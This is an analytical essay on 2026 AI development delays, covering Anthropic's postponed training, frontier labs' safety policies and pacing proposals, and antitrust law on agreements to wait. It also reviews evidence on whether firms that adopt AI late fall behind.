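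How a delay affects Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers depends on whether it postpones release or training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models trail by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if their makers couldn't learn from American ones. When an American developer withholds a release, Chinese developers have no new model to copy from it, so the true gap may hardly change. Postponing training doesn't offer the same protection, because the American developer's own progress slows too. A developer that is alone in withholding its model also gets little of this protection, since Chinese developers can copy whatever Google or OpenAI releases.

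### Publicity, chips and incumbents

Many people doubt that the delays were mainly about safety, and Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case for that doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 had already come out in September and November, so Anthropic still had new products to sell.

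Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also presents the delay as a danger to investors, which makes it harder to dismiss as pure advertising. But a real delay can still be good publicity, and suspicion is reasonable mainly because outsiders can't check the dates. METR and other evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could confirm the dates if their access extends that far.

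A shortage of chips might also explain the delay. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model, so a developer short of computing power could postpone it and call the decision caution. For a few weeks it might earn more by using the chips to serve customers. Anthropic's public accounts are not enough to rule this out. The staff transfers fit this explanation less well, because a shortage of chips is no reason to move senior researchers to security work, although researchers without chips would have less to do.

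Other critics think Anthropic is trying to protect its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued that rules for frontier companies would let established firms write them and keep others out. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods far more easily than a lab still trying to catch up. Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most startups, but not those most likely to become Anthropic's competitors. This is a serious objection to the proposed law, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would delay before any such law exists, when delaying gives its rivals time.

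Safety advocates complain instead that Anthropic gave up too little. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and only sometimes accepts short-term sacrifices for safety. If the two to three days in Lifland's forecast are about right, the delay may have hurt Anthropic little because it changed little. The measures could still be useful, since six weeks of security work can protect a model from theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

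Pressure from employees may also have made the delays less harmful to the companies, since a company whose researchers want it to slow down could lose some of them by refusing. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for a way to slow development, and some people in the industry saw the late-summer training pauses as a direct result (Fortune, 2026).

### When the bill would arrive

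Only OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra has had a visible outcome so far. A new model replaced Astra within weeks and matched the leader. OpenAI may still have lost contracts to Anthropic or Google in October, and any such losses would appear in its fourth-quarter revenue at the earliest.

Customers would not have Anthropic's postponed model yet even if pretraining had started on time, because further training and testing come afterwards. The delay's effect will depend as much on rivals' plans as on Anthropic's. If OpenAI and Google also take longer over their next models, the three companies may launch in the same order as before. If one of those rivals releases a much better model in the spring, the six-week delay could decide which supplier a large company chooses for the year. No one will be able to compare the model Anthropic trains in January with the one it would have trained in November.

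The pause in general release could begin to hurt Anthropic sooner. The company depends heavily on models less than six months old, and Fable 5.2 will be six months old in May 2027.

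## What AI companies have promised, and whether the law lets them agree to wait

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, around the time it began holding back its Mythos model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections.

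### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic explains the change in the introduction to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened, so it gave up the commitment because of a problem it expected. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

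The old promise was not absolute, since the 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers still argue about what such promises meant. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" to read an earlier essay on these promises as saying a developer needn't delay whenever other groups don't.

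Company documents reflect both what managers believe and what they want others to believe, and a firm that wants to keep selling has an obvious reason to argue that stopping alone is pointless. Anthropic's conduct is more informative. It held back Mythos and later postponed a training run, although its policy no longer contained a promise to pause. It seems to think it can withstand delays if it chooses their length, but not a rule that could stop it for as long as a rival kept going.

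An appendix to the policy now ties delay to what competitors do. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, much as the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* slows down until the follower catches up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

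None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless. Waiting alone would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, which is likely because the leading developers are only months apart. Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider its models highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving puts the company near the second condition, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has met it.

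Other developers have tied their safeguards to rivals' behavior in different ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company considers whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could lower the risk Meta assigns to its own.

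OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because the company must announce when it uses it. The clause also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, which must remain stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. Without such a limit, one careless release could give every other developer a reason to relax its own safeguards. The clauses suggest that the companies see little public benefit in staying strict once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of how much revenue the companies expect to lose by waiting.

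All these policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February change. Its board approves each revision after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes what changed, so outsiders can see when it drops a promise, but they can't prevent it.

### From a petition to a White House accord

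Between July and November 2026, people at these companies took four steps that might have led to waiting together.

| Step | Who joined | Who did not | What they promised | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | 1,171 employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI as companies | Most employees of the companies involved | Nothing, since it was a request to the US government | No promise to break |
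| Amodei's essay, September 12 | Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Chinese developers | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no common speed | Evaluators' reports |
| White House accord, September 29 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Chinese developers | Internal controls and outside audits | Audits that companies need not publish |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | The US, China, Google, Meta | Some outside testing, shared alerts about incidents | Alerts and tests, with no common limit to judge them by |

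The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Its signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement describes companies as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which would be useful in a stag hunt. But the signers are not a random sample of their companies' staff, and most of them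 don't decide when their company releases a model.

Amodei's September essay went further. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating limits among developers in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreements with countries such as China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

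These replies contain few commitments that a company could break. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk endorsed no particular policy and that Altman committed OpenAI only to the evaluators. Google's rapid releases that autumn broke no promise, because Hassabis had made none about timing.

Amodei also wrote that pacing among democracies could last only as long as American companies stayed ahead of Chinese ones, because otherwise unpaced Chinese projects would overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Both companies delayed work that autumn, which partly met his challenge.

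Neither government welcomed the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

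The accord has four parts: controls on each company's models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the country could not slow down because it might fall behind China. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while developing AI as fast as it can. If it broke one, the public might never know. Business Today's *Trump's AI push* explains that companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and that the accord specifies no penalties.

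The Paris Call brought in more countries but did not commit its signatories to a common pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, as did France and Canada, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The document calls for outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

### Who would see a company speed up

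Of these measures, only embedded evaluators could so far show a rival what a developer is doing before release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI gave four organizations more limited access, and that it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A long delay would make the reports less useful to a rival.

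Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that any report is wrong, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down might want an evaluator it had chosen itself.

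A limit on speed would be especially hard to check from outside. Amodei modeled it on SALT, the Cold War talks between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data center training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests because countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Evaluators working inside a company avoid part of this problem, but only if the company lets them in.

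### Why an agreement to wait could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to an analysis of pacing agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effect. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

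An agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would probably not save the agreement if a court found that its only purpose was to restrict output. The agreement's wording and structure therefore matter. A court would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

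In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because competitors can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to wait by saying that racing was too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

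AI companies would have a better case for agreeing on a shared safety test than on a limit to how fast they develop AI. Industries often agree on product safety standards, and courts usually judge those under the rule of reason. Amodei's second step includes something like this. A model that reached a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own, would have to pass certain alignment checks before the company developed or deployed it further. Each company could develop its models as fast as it liked up to that point. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI to improve AI look much more like restrictions on output.

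The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time face actual rather than triple damages. The Act could help companies that run a joint safety laboratory. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, so it would do little to protect a promise by companies to slow their separate work.

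No company needs permission to wait by itself, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Holland & Knight notes that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate either, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). In a stag hunt, credible reports from evaluators might be enough for both firms to hold back without promising anything.

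Public offers carry more risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to set out the company's terms for ending a price war with its only competitor. An announcement that "we will slow down if they do" has a similar form but a different purpose. A promise to match a rival's safeguards, like the one in Anthropic's appendix, seems safer because companies normally compete on quality.

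Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to delay AI deployment would differ in that the developers would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that protects people. The Treaty allows restrictions that are indispensable to improving products or promoting technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. An agreement among all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last condition.

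### The lawsuit over September 12

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that the companies agreed, mostly on September 12, to slow down, which makes subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They say antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

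The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that an agreement exists. American courts require more than similar behavior by rivals, and three public messages of support don't obviously amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs could point to Amodei's statement that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." That suggests he knew some discussions could be illegal, but also that he wanted permission before holding them.

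They would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November, and OpenAI and Anthropic can say that each chose to delay for its own reasons. The stronger these defenses are, the less the September 12 endorsements can have slowed any company.

The lawsuit is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published November 16). That ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

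Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. A company that loses normally pays three times the damages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may read its internal messages before the case is decided. Company lawyers would probably advise against private talks about deployment timing while the suit continues, which would leave public statements and outside evaluators as the main ways to reassure a rival.

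### Would pacing work as a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually to raise prices. The American Conservative argues that pacing would have the same effect as a cartel. AI companies lose money because each must keep spending on training to stay level with the others. If all slowed down, each could cut that spending without fear that a rival would overtake it. For customers, this mutual abstention would mean less competition, and it would be profitable for the companies even if AI posed no danger.

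The article also compares Amodei's proposals with the old railway cartels, whose members wanted published rates so that nobody could secretly offer a discount. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. The comparison is partly right, because monitoring makes any agreement between rivals easier to keep, whether it protects the public or the companies' profits.

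But a voluntary slowdown would work poorly as a cartel, because Chinese open models such as Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek could still win some of the same customers. The leading companies would profit reliably only if something held these competitors back too. The strongest part of the objection therefore concerns regulation. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with it, and that an agreement with China would remove the other source of competition.

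In June, Anthropic proposed detailed rules that would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Most startups would therefore be exempt until they became serious competitors.

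Amodei's November essay adds a proposal for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, outlines how he would also require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Thezvi notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum.

Government rules avoid much of the antitrust problem. If a law required every leading developer to pass the same test, each could comply without needing a promise from its rivals. The law would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. Even the plaintiffs in the subscribers' suit don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, Business Standard reports. The Supreme Court has generally protected such joint requests since 1961.

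Government could also supervise talks between the companies without setting the rules itself. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic with some protection from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too want to find a way to structure safety talks. An official who attended the talks and published a record of them could stop companies from discussing prices or customers, but would find it harder to stop them from choosing safety rules that suited their own interests.

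Government involvement therefore answers the legal objection better than the economic one. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Outside testing, narrow rules, and evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay would make that less likely. If the rules were temporary, lawmakers would also have to check whether the rules had made AI safer before renewing them.

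For now, Trump prefers self-policing, so a federal law looks unlikely soon. On November 12, nonprofits turned to the courts instead, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop at the same time, without any agreement among themselves.

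## Companies that use AI and whether late adopters fall behind

Banks, hospitals and manufacturers could keep using AI models already on sale even if a court froze the development of new ones. These adopters have to decide how soon to change the way they work and judge whether competitors that change sooner will take their customers, but they don't have to win a technical race.

### How many companies use AI

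Between October 19 and November 1, 2026, 24.2% of American employers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Another 61.9% said they hadn't, and 13.9% didn't know. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

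The American rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Willison (2026) traces three versions of the question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A factory that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the same factory would have to answer yes. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, probably mostly because of the new wording. It then rose to 40.7% by October without any further change in the question, so adoption itself was growing.

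The old question also gave a misleading picture of the trend. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that AI use had slipped to 11%, weighting firms by number of employees. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed answers to the new question from about 117,000 businesses that winter and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Only about one in ten businesses the Bureau contacted replied, so even these figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests.

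The third version, from October 2026, uses the term "Super Intelligence" because the president ordered federal agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence". In the first results with the new term, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new term caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the slight fall in yes answers is weak evidence that companies are giving up on AI.

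Surveys of other groups produce much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and 69% of the firms were actively using AI. About 55% of American workers say they use it on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* But much of this use is light. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of people use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

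Spending varies even more. Inc. Russia reports figures from Ramp, a financial platform that tracks the payments of more than 85,000 American companies. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI services. The median company spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. An "adopter" can therefore be a firm with a few subscriptions or one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. A study that groups them together will tend to understate what committed adopters gain or lose.

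### Early losses in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on what happens to early adopters. It combines Census surveys of manufacturers with tax records. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and the AI they cover is mostly predictive, such as cameras that spot defective products or software that forecasts when a machine will fail. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021.

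McElheran and colleagues find that AI adopters at first became less productive and later grew faster, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The table gives their estimates for a firm or plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average).

| Comparison | Sample | Result with more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, adjusted for measured differences | About 28,500 plants | Productivity 1.3% lower |
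| Different plants in 2021, using managers' answers about expertise | The same plants | Productivity 44% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | Productivity 1.9% lower |
| Growth from 2017 to 2021 | The firms that survived | Employment growth 0.8 points higher, sales growth 0.5, productivity growth 0.3 |

Reorganizing a factory is disruptive. Stocks of half-finished goods rose at plants that adopted AI, which suggests production ran less smoothly. The plants also bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants dropped some management practices that had worked well, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that losing these practices explains about half of the fall in older plants' productivity.

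Adopters' productivity fell by 1.9% in the first period, and their advantage in productivity growth over the next four years recovered less than a fifth of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two estimates measure productivity slightly differently, but it suggests that the average manufacturer that had not adopted AI by 2017 was still no less productive than the early adopters in 2021. The growth figures include only firms that survived until 2021, so they overstate the adopters' average performance if the early losses drove some of them out of business.

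The average combines very different effects for young and old firms. McElheran and colleagues estimate how the effect changes with a firm's age, and the next table shows the results of their formulas for three ages.

| Age of firm | Productivity by 2017 | Sales growth, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% higher | 1.9 points higher |
| 25 years (about average) | 2.0% lower | 0.4 points higher |
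| 50 years | 4.0% lower | 0.2 points lower |

A young manufacturer that delayed adopting AI while a young rival went ahead would probably have fallen behind, whereas a fifty-year-old firm would have lost little or nothing by waiting. Older firms have more established routines to disrupt. Many banks and hospitals are also old and have established routines, but a study of factories can't show that AI affects them in the same way.

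Generative AI is easier to install than a machine-vision system, and most companies have not yet noticed much effect from AI of any kind. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, the average firm would not fall far behind by waiting that long. However, a few firms could gain much more than the average, and a cautious firm that competes with them could still fall behind.

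Other recent findings are mixed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI in more of their business functions report better commercial performance, but data from a single point in time can't show which came first. A study of public companies, described in Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*, found no link between signs of AI adoption and better operating margins.

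Older research on large companies found bigger gains. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson used résumés and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists American public companies employed. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of these specialists went with roughly 20% more growth in sales, mainly because the companies developed more new products. These companies were hiring people to build AI, a much bigger commitment than buying subscriptions. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) warns that researchers can reach different conclusions because some data sets measure the invention of AI and others measure its use.

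### Were the adopters stronger already?

Large companies adopt AI more often than small ones. Across OECD countries, 52% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms with at least ten, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Yotzov and colleagues also find higher use among younger and more productive firms. If such a firm adopts AI and continues to do well, anyone who simply compares it with non-adopters will attribute to AI success that the firm would have had anyway.

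The plant data show how misleading such a comparison can be. Before McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, plants with one standard deviation more AI use produced about 10% more value; afterward, the difference was close to zero. Once they also accounted for management practices, plant age and capital equipment, the plants that used more AI were 1.3% less productive. The apparent benefit arose largely because big, well-equipped plants use more AI.

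Adjustments can only account for differences that someone has measured. Comparing each firm with itself in 2012 and 2017 removes the effect of anything about the firm that stayed the same, even if no survey asked about it. This method reasonably assumes that almost no firm used AI in 2012. It can't rule out that firms already heading for trouble turned to AI as a remedy, but *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a plant's earlier productivity doesn't predict its use of AI, which makes that explanation less likely. Yotzov and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI users were more productive, possibly because their survey covers other industries and more recent tools.

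The estimate of a 44% loss deserves much less weight. It is based on whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI (by 0.083 standard deviations) and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes that whole gap to the small difference in AI use by dividing the gap by 0.083, which multiplies any error in the gap by about twelve.

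The estimate may also be wrong because managers who named cost as the barrier, or who saw no use for AI, count as not lacking expertise. Managers who complained about missing expertise had perhaps already found a good use for AI, and they may simply have run better plants. McElheran and colleagues test their assumption on two groups of plants where expertise shouldn't affect adoption, and the results support it. Even so, they apply the 44% only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision depended on expertise.

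Babina and her co-authors dealt with the same problem by looking at where companies recruited. Some had long hired from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, so they could find specialists more easily when demand rose sharply. These companies grew faster, which suggests that AI caused at least some of the growth. None of these researchers could assign AI to firms at random, and the Italian field experiment randomly assigned only information about competitors.

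### Holding back because of risk

None of the performance studies described here separates firms that delayed AI because they thought it unsafe from firms that lacked money, staff or interest. In the survey of manufacturers, 43% of plant managers named cost as the main barrier, 28% saw no use for AI, 12% lacked expertise and 9% cited employees' attitudes. Only 1% cited uncertainty about regulation or industry standards. The published categories don't include safety, so a manager who feared that an AI-controlled machine would injure someone could have been counted in any of them.

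More recent surveys do include questions about risk. In MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 47% of workers at small American businesses name privacy or security concerns as a barrier, while 41% say it is unclear how AI applies to their business. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey by the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers barriers, trust and safety, and companies' rules on using AI. If researchers could link answers like these to each firm's later sales, they could compare firms that held back for safety with similar firms that did not.

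Even data on individual jobs don't separate caution from other reasons for low AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, find that clerical and administrative workers use generative AI less than forecasts based on their tasks would suggest. They think compliance and data-privacy rules may be part of the reason, but also that these workers may have modest technical skills. Low use could therefore mean that an employer is limiting risk or that it just needs to offer training.

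Firms in regulated industries also use AI. Among very large American finance firms, 50% to 60% used it last winter, a rate similar to that in information and professional services. AI use in health care grew faster than in businesses overall, rising from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the overall rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

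These rates count any use of AI, so a hospital that lets AI write appointment letters but bars it from diagnosis is an adopter in the Census data, just like one that uses AI for both. The important decisions in regulated industries are probably about individual tasks, and the official figures can't show whether a hospital loses patients by keeping AI out of the riskiest ones.

In February 2023, JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT, and Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs imposed restrictions at about the same time. JPMorgan gave tens of thousands of employees its own AI assistant in 2024 and made a record profit that year. The restriction evidently did no serious damage, though a bank's profit depends far more on interest rates and lending than on chatbots. JPMorgan's main rivals were also holding back, so this was closer to a shared delay than to one firm waiting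 while others went ahead.

Cases of companies that withdrew an AI system are just as hard to interpret. McElheran and colleagues mention the Swedish payments company Klarna, which replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people again because the service was poor. Competitors that had kept their staff avoided the expense of both changes. But customers notice poor service much sooner than they notice most safety risks.

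The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid withdrew a facial recognition system that had hurt people. It used the system from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, and the Federal Trade Commission later found that the system had wrongly flagged innocent customers. In December 2023 the Commission barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. By then the company was bankrupt after years of heavy debt and opioid lawsuits, which would make it impossible to identify any business it lost to competitors because it lacked facial recognition.

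### When an adopter can afford to wait

A company that waits to adopt AI can buy a better model later, often at a lower price. The average price that Ramp's customers paid to process a million tokens fell by 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026. Part of that fall may reflect a change in what companies buy. Customer support, for which companies often choose cheaper models, grew from 0.8% of their AI spending in June to 13.3% in October.

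Most firms, though, spend too little on AI for this saving to matter. A company with 100 employees and median spending would save about $340 a month if its bill fell by 21%. A company of the same size that spent as much per employee as the typical firm in Ramp's top 1% would save more than $200,000 a month. Only the heaviest users therefore have a serious reason to wait for prices to fall, and they would probably also lose the most by going without AI.

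Most adopters would save more by learning from other firms' mistakes. McElheran and colleagues suggest that the early losses may shrink as the technology matures and firms learn from one another how to reorganize around it. A late adopter could hire a manager who has already taken a factory through the change, and it would have a clearer idea of what AI is good for. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

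Waiting sets a firm back more when it needs something it can't buy quickly. American factories that use AI also tend to use cloud computing and predictive analytics, and a firm that still keeps its maintenance records on paper would need time to build up usable data. Every firm also has to reorganize its own work. A company that starts four years after its rival may be taking its early losses just as the rival begins to grow. It would then be furthest behind some time after it had adopted AI.

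A cautious firm can do much of this preparation without using AI for anything dangerous. A hospital could put its records in order, train staff to use AI for routine paperwork, and run a diagnostic system alongside its doctors without acting on the results. It would then lose only what the risky use would have earned, and could start quickly once it trusted the system. Sukwoong Choi's model implies that a firm with weak security may even profit most by waiting until its controls improve.

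McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI became about 40% more productive when other plants in the same firm used it. That figure relies on the same answers about expertise as the 44% loss, so its size is doubtful. If the effect is real, a manufacturer with several plants could confine a risky system to one or two of them and still apply what it learns at the others.

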